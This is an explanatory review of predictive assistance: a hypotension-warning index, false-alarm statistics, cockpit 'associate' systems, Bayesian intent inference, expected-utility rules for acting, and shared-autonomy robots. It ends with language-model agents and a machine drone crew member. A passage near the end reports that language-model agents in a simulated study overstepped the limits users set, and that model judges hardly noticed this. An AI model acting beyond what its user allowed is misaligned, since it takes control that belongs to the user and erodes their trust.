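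| Result | Index group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Received a drug to raise pressure or strengthen the heart | 89.1% | 76.9% |

Only the difference in drug use was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but injuries were rarer than expected, so the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from a 46% lower risk to a 49% higher one, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. The meta-analysis doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because most of its 1,310 patients with kidney data came from this trial.

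The researchers did not collect data on blood pressure during the operations, and nobody was in the theatre to check whether staff followed the protocol. The index group may have had much less hypotension without benefiting from it, which would cast doubt on the strategy of preventing readings below 65 mmHg. Alternatively, the two groups may have had similar pressures, in which case better compliance with the protocol might help.

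Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the numbers*, give several reasons to doubt the strategy. Hypotension may partly be a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation, which damage the kidneys in other ways. Blood flow through the kidney also depends on the pressure in its veins, which abdominal surgery can raise. Vasopressors raise blood pressure by tightening vessels, including some in the kidney, so earlier treatment could cancel part of its own benefit. The paper also contrasts the trial with an earlier one, INPRESS, in which doctors based each patient's target on their normal pressure and fewer patients had organ damage. Even a perfect forecast of a drop to 65 mmHg may be of little use for a patient who needs a pressure of 80.

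Edwards Lifesciences has designed its own trial with complications after surgery as the outcome.

### Prediction, protocol or earlier treatment

Wijnberge and colleagues gave one group an index, a protocol and an earlier point to start treatment, so any of the three could have reduced the hypotension. A protocol alone can help by making staff look for the cause and choose a treatment promptly, whatever triggered the alarm.

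Having a protocol doesn't seem to explain all of the reduction in hypotension, because two trials found less hypotension with the index even though their control groups also followed a structured plan for fluids and drugs. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy*, a trial in thoracic surgery, found fewer and shorter episodes with the index. Tsoumpa and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, also found less hypotension in a trial of 99 patients, but their index group spent more time with high blood pressure, which they thought was probably due to overtreatment.

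Earlier treatment is harder to rule out as the reason for the benefit. In *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, a trial of 60 patients, clinicians treated one group when the index passed 85 and the other when blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg. This design strongly favored the index because the control group received treatment only after becoming hypotensive. The median score for the depth and duration of hypotension was 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 mmHg without it.

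Suppose a patient's pressure is falling by 2 mmHg a minute. An ordinary alarm set at 75 mmHg would sound five minutes before the pressure reached 65, without any machine learning. If the pressure were falling by 20 mmHg a minute, the same alarm would give only 30 seconds' notice. The index would be most useful in the second case, but only if the waveform changes shape before the pressure drops.

A fair test would give both groups the same protocol but start treatment at an index of 85 in one and at a pressure of, say, 73 mmHg in the other. None of these trials did this, so their results support treating earlier but don't show that using the index is better than using a simple pressure threshold.

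### How the training data may have spoiled the index

The strongest reason to suspect that a plain alarm would do as well is how the developers chose their examples. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, reviewed the original description. For each episode of hypotension, the developers took a sample from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, regardless of the pressure at that moment. For comparison, they took samples from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg and which were at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension.

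A patient whose pressure stays at 70 mmHg for the whole operation never becomes hypotensive, but contributes nothing to the comparison because no stretch of the recording is above 75. The only readings of 70 left in the data come from patients whose pressure was about to fall below 65. A model trained on these examples should learn that a current pressure under 75 always leads to hypotension. Below that level, the other features of the waveform could only make its predictions worse.

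This would explain a suspicious result in the original paper. At one threshold, the index caught more than 60% of the episodes with almost no false alarms, which is hard to believe because a surgeon's next cut can change the pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated pressure readings that were only moderately good at predicting hypotension, then removed the low readings from the comparison group. The apparent accuracy rose sharply, and the graph had the same odd shape as the published one.

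Researchers often summarise such accuracy as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case with hypotension higher than one without. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The index scored 0.95 in its original validation and 0.77 in a study by Ranucci and colleagues that avoided the biased selection, though the second figure comes from only 77 episodes.

Later comparisons with blood pressure alone suggest the same conclusion. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which ranking the readings by the index almost exactly reversed their ranking by current pressure (a rank correlation of 0.99 in magnitude). Mulder and colleagues (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, compared the index with fixed pressure thresholds and found that the two methods predicted hypotension equally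 well. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, want new evidence that the index can outperform a free alarm set at 70–75 mmHg.

The index's developers had argued from the start that leaving out pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg was not an important limitation. An alarm followed by a fall to 67 mmHg is technically false, but it may still be useful to the anaesthetist. One validation study also found the index more accurate than current pressure (0.93 against 0.81), although Enevoldsen and Vistisen saw signs of the same selection problem in its results for the index. *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and Jian, 2024) addressed the charge of bias by analysing data from earlier studies twice. The first analysis used the original backward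 method, which starts from known episodes, and the second ran forwards, following the readings in the order an anaesthetist sees them.

Forward analysis is the right way to test an alarm because it includes the awkward readings that the backward method discards. But it tests a finished model, so it can't make up for what the training data left out. The argument about near misses is also reasonable, but it applies equally to a plain alarm set at 75 mmHg. On the present evidence, the index is a usable early warning whose advantage over a higher pressure limit is small at best. The trial results also fit this conclusion, because an index that largely tracks the current pressure would still have led anaesthetists to treat earlier.

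### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate predictor can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 separate predictions and hypotension follows in 5% of cases (the base rate). The monitor raises an alarm in 80% of these cases (its sensitivity) and raises none in 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | Hypotension follows | No hypotension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
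| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are true. This share is the alarm's precision, which clinical papers call its positive predictive value. It is low because cases are rare, so the 10% of non-cases that trigger an alarm outnumber the 80% of cases that do. Catching every case would raise the precision only to 34%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 46%.

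The share of the monitor's alarms that are true can therefore vary widely between wards, depending on how common hypotension is. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* tested the index on 41 people in intensive care with COVID-19, 93% of whom had at least one episode of hypotension. At a threshold of 90, its sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 87%, and 69% of the alarms were true. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 5%, only 27% of the alarms would be true. The median time from alarm to hypotension was just under four minutes, which is enough time to give a drug but not to investigate much.

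Published figures for the index's precision range from 12.6% to 93.2%. Enevoldsen and Vistisen warn against reading either figure as the chance that a real patient is about to become hypotensive, because the researchers chose how many episodes and non-episodes to include. They suggest measuring how often hypotension follows an alarm within 3 to 10 minutes, and what share of episodes had an alarm beforehand. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) uses similar measures to compare the index with pressure limits, and adds the time between the alarm and the hypotension.

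### What false alarms do to the anaesthetist

People who hear many alarms that need no action start to respond slowly or not at all, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more episodes of low blood pressure but worsens alarm fatigue. Auto-GCAS's designers faced the same trade-off and settled it with their nuisance budget.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means staying relaxed while it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed events should mainly reduce reliance. In a 2007 laboratory experiment, however, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both. An anaesthetist who no longer trusts the index may therefore ignore its alarms and keep checking the pressure when it is silent, so the index no longer saves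 any attention.

Clinicians can ignore some alarms and still have calibrated trust in the system. If 30% of alarms are true, clinicians should usually check the patient and the other readings before giving a drug. A protocol that requires treatment at every alarm would treat about two patients unnecessarily for each one who needed it. This overtreatment may be why Tsoumpa and colleagues saw more high blood pressure, and it would also fit the heavier drug use in the 917-patient trial. Low compliance is a failure only if clinicians ignore alarms they should have acted on, and a later section gives a rule for when a prediction is worth acting on.

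Anaesthetists can't easily learn from experience which alarms to believe. If the index reaches 88, the anaesthetist gives a vasopressor, and the pressure then stays at 72, either the treatment worked or the alarm was false. Clinicians who always treat could come to trust the index too much, because every unnecessary dose looks like a success. Hospitals could reduce this problem by recording the index for a while without displaying it and comparing its predictions with what happened under usual care.

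### Assistants that anticipate the surgeon

Proposed surgical assistants would go further than the index by predicting what a member of the team is about to do. Experienced scrub nurses, who pass instruments to the surgeon, already do this. They learn each surgeon's habits and often have the next instrument ready before anyone asks. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) proposes robotic scrub assistants that would pass and track instruments under the nurse's supervision. It also describes software "co-pilots" that would follow the operation on video, predict its next stages and advise the team.

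Such an assistant would have to recognise the current step, predict the next one, and then choose between preparing an instrument and handing it over. A wrong guess does little harm if the robot has only moved a clamp to the front of the tray, but it is more serious if the robot holds out the clamp when the surgeon needs suction for unexpected bleeding.

Researchers have tested parts of this separately. The article lists one system, SWAG, that predicts the coming stages of an operation from two collections of surgical videos, and another that predicts the next instrument during gallbladder removal. A third recognises instruments in videos of trays. Most of these tests used recordings, where the surgeon can't react to the machine. A system might predict the next instrument correctly in 90% of recorded cases and still slow down a real operation if the surgeon has to stop and refuse the wrong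 instrument in the other 10%.

Robots have also carried out surgical steps by themselves, but mainly on animals or animal tissue. STAR has joined sections of intestine in pigs, and SRT-H has performed gallbladder surgery on organs from dead pigs. Both robots showed skill at cutting or stitching, which is different from anticipating what a human colleague will do. The article reports that surgical AI has had limited effect so far because developers typically train their models on only dozens of cases, too few to cover the differences between hospitals, patients and surgeons. The robots now used on patients can follow a planned path or keep an instrument within set boundaries, but a clinician must still control them directly.

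## Cockpit systems that infer what the pilot intends

Software that predicts a surgeon's next instrument has mostly been tested on recorded video. In the 1980s, military aviation researchers took on a harder version of the problem. They wanted a cockpit computer that could infer a pilot's plan from the controls used and the state of the mission, then rearrange the displays and divide the work to suit that plan.

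### The associate programmes

The pilot of a single-seat fighter must fly, navigate, watch for threats and manage weapons, and the sensors supply more information than one person can absorb. In the mid-1980s the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Pilot's Associate programme to deal with this overload. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million to build a version, as Miller and Dorneich recount in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (2006), and by 1991 both had demonstrated a full mission in simulation. The US Army then spent nearly $80 million on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for attack and scout helicopters with two pilots. That programme ended in 1999 with a year of flight tests in a modified Apache.

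The designers chose the word "associate" for a working relationship in which the machine could start some tasks itself and even interrupt the pilot, but only in the service of the pilot's goals and, where possible, with the pilot's permission. Pilots could give that permission before take-off. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which fuel stopped transferring between tanks. The associate traced the fault to a stuck valve, toggled the valve because the pilot had authorised this on the ground, and told the pilot what it had done.

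Freeing the valve was still reactive assistance, since a fault triggered it and the software could do it without inferring the pilot's intent. Choosing which displays a pilot needs next, however, depends on the pilot's plan.

### Matching actions to plans

The Pilot's Associate stored its knowledge of flying as a graph, with goals and the plans that serve them in the upper levels and the pilot's individual actions at the bottom. In *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, Rouse and Hammer use the example of a pilot who raises the landing gear to explain how it worked.

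Four plans in the graph could explain that action. The pilot may be climbing after take-off or going around after a rejected approach. The pilot may also be cycling the gear up and down because it failed to lock, or may have given up on the gear and decided to land on the aircraft's belly. Each link between an action and a plan has a rule that checks whether the explanation fits. The belly landing, for example, fits only if no more than one of the three gear legs works after several attempts.

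Once a plan passes its rule, the software searches upward for a goal that the plan would serve, then for a larger plan that the goal would serve, until it reaches one it already counts as active. If a pilot raises the gear just after leaving the runway, for example, the software infers that the pilot is climbing as part of a departure it was already following. Other links prevent two incompatible plans, such as a normal landing and a low-thrust landing, from being active together. The software also displays the information listed as required for each active plan, which for a normal landing might include a map of the airport and its radio frequencies.

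If no plan explains an action, a separate part of the software checks whether the pilot has made a mistake. This is useful when a tired pilot forgets a step, but an unusual plan can also look like an error.

Rouse and Hammer report that a live demonstration would have run several times slower than real time on the computers of the time, so the developers recorded one and played it back at normal speed. A pilot could watch the displays change but could not influence them.

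### A helicopter cockpit that rearranges itself

By the late 1990s the software was fast enough for crews to fly with it. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the part of the helicopter associate that managed the cockpit. Before take-off, designers loaded a network of the mission's tasks, with the information each task needed and the pilots' preferences. In flight, the software marked tasks as started or finished based on the crew's actions and outside events. Whenever the set of active tasks changed, it worked out a new cockpit arrangement, although the crew only occasionally saw a difference.

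Suppose a crew is flying towards an area it has to scout, with routes and checkpoints on the map. The sensors detect an enemy vehicle, which activates a task called "actions on contact". The software removes most of the navigation symbols, marks the threat and the area its weapons can reach, and zooms the map in on the terrain nearby. If the crew then decides to attack, a weapons page may replace the co-pilot's flight display. The software moves pop-up windows to where they cover the least important symbols.

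This example required little intent inference, because the sensors detected the threat. But they couldn't detect rifle fire from the ground. If the pilot suddenly swerved, swung the weapons round and started talking on the radio, the software compared these actions with stored templates and inferred that the crew was under attack. It could then switch to the threat displays without direct evidence of a threat.

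The full design also divided tasks between the two pilots and the automation. For a report on an enemy position, the crew might permit three options: the co-pilot writes it, the software drafts it for the co-pilot's approval, or the software sends it on its own. The software chose among the permitted options based on the crew's estimated workload and how far each option departed from their preferences.

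In the Air Force's earlier version, pilots could ignore a suggestion but could not correct the software's picture of their plans. The Army's version added four small illuminated buttons at the top right of each pilot's instrument panel. These briefly showed the current phase of the mission and the most important task that the software had inferred for the pilot, the co-pilot and itself. If a task was wrong, the pilot could press its button and specify a different one. The buttons made the inference observable and directable but didn't explain it. Mosier and colleagues point out that pilots could not ask either associate for its reasons the way they could ask a human colleague.

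### What eight pilots thought of it

Boeing tested the helicopter associate in its simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Eight pilots flew in four crews after two weeks of training, including almost 11 hours each in the simulator. Every crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half with the associate and half without it. The experimenters varied which condition came first. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions, so the comparison isolated the associate's contribution.

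Pilots rated their workload at 46 points on average with the associate and 57 without it, on a standard 100-point scale. They reported less time pressure and less mental and physical effort with it, and rated their own effectiveness a little over half a point higher on a five-point scale. Three of the four display functions reached the developers' pass mark of 3.5, also on a five-point scale. The buttons for seeing and correcting the inferred tasks scored between 4.0 and 4.4, where 4 meant "of considerable use".

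The pilots also complained that pop-up windows did not always appear where they expected and that the automatic map zoom was too coarse. Some felt they had received too little training with the buttons. The software usually recognised when a crew was responding to a threat (4.15, where 4 meant "frequently"), but it sometimes switched to the threat displays when the crew meant to fly past. It also confused a planned attack with an unexpected encounter. Even so, all eight pilots left every display function on throughout their full missions, although they could have switched any of them off.

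Miller and Hannen suggest that the pilots tolerated these mistakes because the software was predictable and its inferences were visible. That is plausible, but the trial can't establish it because no crew flew with the associate but without the buttons. The results are also opinions, which the system's developers gathered from eight people who knew which condition they were flying.

The trial also left out the most ambitious parts of the design. The software inferred intent for only one task, actions on contact, and it never reallocated tasks between the crew and the automation because time and money were limited. This may help explain why the results differed from those of the Air Force programme. Mosier and colleagues cite an evaluation in which fighter pilots' workload rose when priorities changed quickly, as they shifted responsibilities to the associate. The helicopter crews did not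 have to shift responsibilities, so their lower workload is evidence for well-chosen displays more than for automation that takes over tasks.

The Army later flew the system in more than 90 flight tests, according to Miller and Dorneich. Other countries also built associates. Germany's CASSY, reviewed in *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), inferred an airline pilot's intentions and pointed out actions that didn't fit the situation. More recently, Brand and Schulte built a helicopter associate that adapts its help to the crew's workload as well as their tasks (*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, 2021).

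### Putting a probability on a goal

The associates inferred intent mainly by logical deduction from the mission plan and what the aircraft could do. Deduction can rule out explanations, but it doesn't show how much more likely one remaining explanation is than another. Modern systems usually assign probabilities to the pilot's possible intentions. An early example of this approach is the prototype in Cooper, Horvitz and Curry's *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), which tracked the likelihood of three competing goals during a flight and updated it as the pilot acted or radar results came in.

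The revision follows Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal after seeing an action is proportional to how likely the goal was beforehand, multiplied by how likely someone with that goal would be to take that action:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

Suppose the crew of the airliner with the sick passenger has only two possible goals, to divert or to continue to the destination. The numbers here are invented. After the call from the cabin, the software estimates a 20% probability of a diversion. The crew then opens the information page for a nearby airport. Of crews who intend to divert, 80% would do this within the next few minutes, compared with 10% of crews who intend to continue. Multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability of opening the page given that goal yields 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for diverting and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for continuing. The probability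 of a diversion therefore rises to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or 66.7%.

Next, the crew requests the weather at that airport. If 60% of diverting crews and 10% of continuing crews would make this request, the probability that the crew intends to divert rises to 92.3%.

That second step assumes that the two actions are independent once the goal is known, which is often false. Crews who open an airport page out of habit may also check the weather out of habit. If 40% of the continuing crews who had opened the page also requested the weather, the probability would rise only to 75%. A system that ignores such habits assigns too high a probability because it counts much the same evidence twice.

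The starting probability also matters. If it were 1%, the same two actions would raise the software's estimate to only 33%, for the same reason that most blood pressure alarms can be false when hypotension is rare.

### When a guess is good enough to act on

Once a machine has estimated the probability that a user intends something, it still needs a rule for choosing what to do. The standard rule comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which proposed choosing the option with the highest expected utility, meaning its average value to the user, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Horvitz illustrated the rule with LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing.

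Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, and let u be the value of each outcome:

Value of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

Value of waiting = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

The gain from a right action, g, is how much better it is to act than to wait when the user has the goal. The cost of a wrong action, c, is how much worse it is to act than to wait when the user doesn't. Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of acting leaves p × g − (1 − p) × c. Acting is better when this is positive, which means when

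p > c ÷ (c + g)

If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should act only when it is more than 90% sure, because 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the harm and the good are equal, it should act when it is more than 50% sure.

The threshold therefore depends on the action. In the diversion example, showing two airports in a corner of the screen does little harm if the crew means to continue, so it might be worth doing at 66.7%. Loading a new route into the flight computer could cause serious trouble, so it should wait for much stronger evidence. LookOut worked similarly. If it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

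Asking the crew is often better than either acting or waiting. Suppose loading the right diversion route gains 10 points compared with waiting, and loading one the crew doesn't want loses 90. Asking first gains only 8 points if the crew wants to divert, because the question takes a little time, and loses 4 if they don't.

| Probability of a diversion | Wait | Ask | Load the route | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
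| 20% | 0 | −1.6 | −70.0 | Wait |
| 66.7% | 0 | 4.0 | −23.3 | Ask |
| 92.3% | 0 | 7.1 | 2.3 | Ask |
| 99% | 0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | Load the route |

If the software can't ask the crew, it should load the route when its confidence is above 90%, but if it can, asking is best from 33% up to almost 98%. When a question takes the crew little effort, a machine needs more confidence to act alone, because it can ask instead of leaving the crew without help.

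The threshold for acting also changes from minute to minute. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, while a missed opportunity does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. In an emergency a pilot is both concentrating and in a hurry, so it isn't obvious whether a machine should act more readily or less. LookOut partly avoided the problem by delaying its offers of help. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they would accept help, so the program waited longer when the message was longer.

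The rule works well only if its inputs are accurate. If the software's "90%" predictions come true only 70% of the time, it will act too often. Designers also have to either put numbers on things like a pilot's annoyance and a lost minute or set the threshold directly and let users adjust it, as LookOut did. The rule is still worth using, because any system that acts on a guess has a threshold, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Microsoft's animated paperclip, Clippy, which Miller and Dorneich call the most widely deployed relative of the associates, is still notorious for offering unwanted help.

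### Sharing the controls continuously

When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the machine can't stop to ask a question every half second. It has to combine its own commands with the person's as they move. In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa described a general way to do this, which they called policy blending. The machine predicts which object the person is reaching for, works out how it would move there itself, and takes a weighted average of the two commands:

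movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

The weight α can depend on the machine's confidence. Suppose the person moves the hand left at 2 cm per second and the machine would move it left at 6 cm per second. The hand then moves at 3 cm per second if α is 0.25 and at 5 cm per second if α is 0.75. If the machine can't identify which object the person wants, α stays near zero and the person gets almost no help.

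Waiting to settle on one goal before helping wastes time when different goals call for the same first move. If two cups stand side by side at the back of a table, the hand has to go forward whichever one the person wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani et al., 2015) describes a system that helps while the goal is still uncertain. It keeps a probability that each object is the goal, estimates how much a movement would help with each, and chooses the movement that helps most on average.

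People finished faster with this system than with blending, but their preferences were mixed and leaned slightly towards blending. The researchers had not expected this, because earlier studies had found people willing to give up control for efficiency. One participant who preferred blending had sometimes pushed against the assistance even when it was heading for the right object, apparently because they disliked how it moved.

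The follow-up, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), found that the preference depends on the task. The new method again beat the predict-first approach on every objective measure in both steering tasks. Users also significantly preferred it in the more complex task, which involved eating. So people may give up speed to keep control when they find a task easy enough to do themselves, and accept more help when the task is hard. With only two tasks, this is just a reasonable guess. But a designer who measures only completion time could build a system that users would rather switch off.

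Pilots have stronger reasons to want control because they are responsible for what the aircraft does. Miller and Dorneich report that operators often refused to use associate systems in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them. They mainly warn later designers against relying too heavily on inferred intent.

### How the inference goes wrong

An unusual plan is the hardest case, because the software can only choose among the plans it has. Suppose the captain of the airliner is an instructor quizzing a trainee about nearby airports. They open the airport page and request the weather, and the software assigns a 92.3% probability to their being about to divert. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the true goal is missing, the software can assign a high probability to a wrong one instead of showing uncertainty. Designers can add an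 "anything else" option, but they then have to estimate how people with unknown plans would behave.

Rouse and Hammer list many sensible reasons for handling the landing gear unusually. A pilot may lower it early because the hydraulic system is failing and might not work later. After engine damage, a pilot may lower it very late because the aircraft might be unable to climb away with the gear down. On take-off, a pilot with a hydraulic failure may leave it down and return to land at once. A rule based on altitude and speed would treat all three as mistakes and show the pilot an error message during an emergency.

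The developers can also confuse what a pilot should do with what the pilot is doing. A rule that infers a low-thrust landing from a damaged engine can be wrong, because a pilot with healthy engines may be practising one and a pilot with a damaged engine may not have noticed the damage. Rouse and Hammer argue that the rule should look at how much thrust the pilot is actually using. On flight 447, software that made this mistake would have inferred that the pilots were following the correct procedure when they were not.

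People also change their minds. Suppose the airline's doctors decide that the sick passenger is only having a panic attack, and the crew closes the airport page. If continuing crews are four times as likely as diverting crews to close it, the software's estimated probability of a diversion falls only from 92.3% to 75%, because the earlier evidence still outweighs the new. It therefore still predicts a diversion that the crew has already abandoned. A better model includes some chance that the goal changes at each moment, but if that chance is too high, the software drops a correct inference whenever the pilot pauses. It is much faster for the pilot to tell the software that the plan has changed. Miller and Dorneich describe crews who could tell the helicopter associate, in effect, that they weren't going to attack, so "please quit trying to help me do so".

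The machine can also change the behaviour it interprets. In the 2015 robot experiment, some people who liked the assistance learned to give the joystick only a slight push and let the system do the rest. Their input contained less information about their goal than the full steering movements of someone working alone. Similarly, a pilot who discovers that a button brings up a useful map may press it for the map, without intending to carry out the plan that the designers associated with the button. A model trained on pilots who fly without the assistant could become less accurate once they fly with it.

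Even an accepted suggestion is ambiguous evidence of what the pilot intends. A pilot who accepts a route the software proposes may have wanted it or may have had no time to consider another. Rouse and Hammer note that in testing, a pilot's agreement with a display only weakly supports the software's reasoning. They recommend also offering displays that should be wrong according to the graph, since a pilot who rejects these provides much stronger support.

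Some designers avoid inference. In an approach called Playbook, the operator calls a "play", as in team sports, and the automation carries out the steps with as much independence as that play allows. Mosier and colleagues report that demonstrations, mostly with drones and ground robots, generally support the claims that Playbook lowers workload and improves awareness. The operator states the intention explicitly, but Playbook can't suggest a play that the operator hasn't thought of.

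### Language-model agents and learning when not to act

Software agents built on large language models now face the same problem in office work. They can read a user's messages, files and calendar, so engineers no longer have to draw a graph of every plan. An agent might notice that a report lacks a summary and write one before anyone asks. In *Proactive Computing*, Lee (2026) argues that determining whether, when and how a system should act on someone's behalf is now a harder problem than improving prediction.

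*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten simulated scenarios, each covering seven to ten days. Every scenario had three versions of the user, who differed in how much they wanted the agent to do without approval. The researchers scored 23 combinations of language model and supporting software on how useful their work was, how well they timed it, and whether they went as far as the user wanted and no further.

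Even the strongest agents had trouble putting off work that competed with what the user was doing. The usefulness of an agent's work correlated only weakly with its timing (0.31) and with how well it respected the user's limits (0.34). A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more restrained, and developers have to test for restraint separately. They can't easily use another language model for that test, because when models judged how far a user would trust an agent, their scores mostly depended on the quality of the work and barely changed when the agent had overstepped.

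In a companion study, 30 participants responded to scenarios involving an agent. Their trust fell sharply after the agent did more or less than they wanted just once, even though its work was correct, and did not always recover when the agent returned to the behaviour they preferred. They often rejected help that competed with a task in progress but accepted it if the agent worked while they were away, even when they would have to correct the result. The participants were reacting to described situations, so their responses may not match how people treat an agent they depend on every day.

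The preference for work done in the background suggests a refinement of Horvitz's rule. Oh and colleagues distinguish between preparing something, suggesting it and carrying it out. Preparation that the user doesn't see does almost no harm if the guess is wrong, so an agent can start it even when the user probably won't need the result. The diversion software could calculate fuel for nearby airports when the chance of a diversion is only 20%, and display nothing until the crew shows interest. This needs spare computing power, which the Pilot's Associate never had.

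An agent has difficulty learning from experience when not to act, because acting hides what would have happened otherwise. LookOut learned from whether users opened the calendar themselves soon after reading an email, which showed whether they had wanted it. A program that opens the calendar first can't observe this. Similarly, an anaesthetist who treats every alarm can't discover which ones were false. Holding back sometimes, at least where a delay is harmless, would let the agent keep learning.

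Users can also set the limits themselves, as the helicopter crews did when they approved ways of dividing tasks before take-off. Oh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who lets an agent change test code freely but wants to review changes to the application. If the programmer starts reviewing the test code too after several errors, the agent should treat this as a sign of lost trust and go back to making suggestions.

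## A machine crew member that did not volunteer information

A crew member that does its own job and answers questions correctly but never volunteers information is harder to notice than an assistant that interrupts too often. The psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues in Arizona studied this problem by giving a machine one of the three seats in a simulated drone crew. Crew members could only exchange typed messages, so the researchers could count how often they pushed information (sent it unasked) and how often they pulled it (asked for it).

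### The drone task

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a crew that has to photograph ground targets during 40-minute missions. The navigator plans the route and has the speed and altitude limits for each point along it. The pilot controls the drone, and the photographer controls the camera. Each member's screen shows only part of the information, so nobody can do the job alone.

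The crew has to exchange information in the same order for every target. Suppose the next target is H-area. The navigator sends the pilot its name and limits. The photographer's camera settings work only above 3,000 feet, so the photographer asks the pilot to climb, and the two agree on a height and speed within the navigator's limits. Once the photographer has a good photograph, he or she tells both colleagues, and the pilot flies on. If the photographer forgets to send that message, the drone may stay near the target until somebody asks about the photograph.

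In an earlier experiment by the same group, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a message, so a question and its answer would take about 21 seconds in waiting alone. The group scores efficiency by giving a crew 1,000 points for each target, then subtracting one point for every second the drone spends inside the target area and 200 for a missed or bad photograph (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019, *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*). An avoidable question asked while the drone is inside the target area could therefore lose the crew about 20 points.

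### Three kinds of pilot

The main experiment had 30 crews, ten with each of three kinds of pilot. In one group the pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates human memory and reasoning. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In another group the pilot was a novice, recruited like the other participants. In the third, a trained experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions in one seven-hour session.

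| Average result | Cognitive model | Novice | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the model scored about as well overall as crews with a novice, with no statistically significant difference. But the model's crews were significantly less efficient at the targets, where the three members had to coordinate most closely. Crews with the experimenter beat both other groups on both measures. They also improved with practice, while the scores of the model's crews fell from the first mission to the last.

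The figures may overstate the model's performance. In four missions, technical faults stopped it from interacting with its crew, even when people sent it clear and timely messages. The researchers treated the affected scores as missing and estimated them statistically. This is reasonable for studying normal teamwork, but a real crew would have had to deal with the failures.

In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the model had averaged 889 points, well above the novice pilots' average, but with human partners it averaged 608. The model could evidently fly the missions when its partners behaved as its developers expected, and testing it without human partners would not have revealed the problem.

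### How the people around it changed

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the crews with the model asked for information more than they volunteered it. Crew members normally ask fewer questions as they learn what the others need. In the novice crews, questions about one another's status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, and in the experimenter's crews they fell from 17.9 to 12.7. In the model's crews the number hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.8. These crews also repeated their requests more often than the experimenter's crews did.

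However, the crews with the model sent far more status updates than questions, and they asked fewer questions than either of the other groups. Demir, McNeese and Cooke also report that the all-human crews volunteered more information and asked for more. It is therefore safer to say that the crews with the model exchanged less information of both kinds and didn't develop the habit of anticipating one another.

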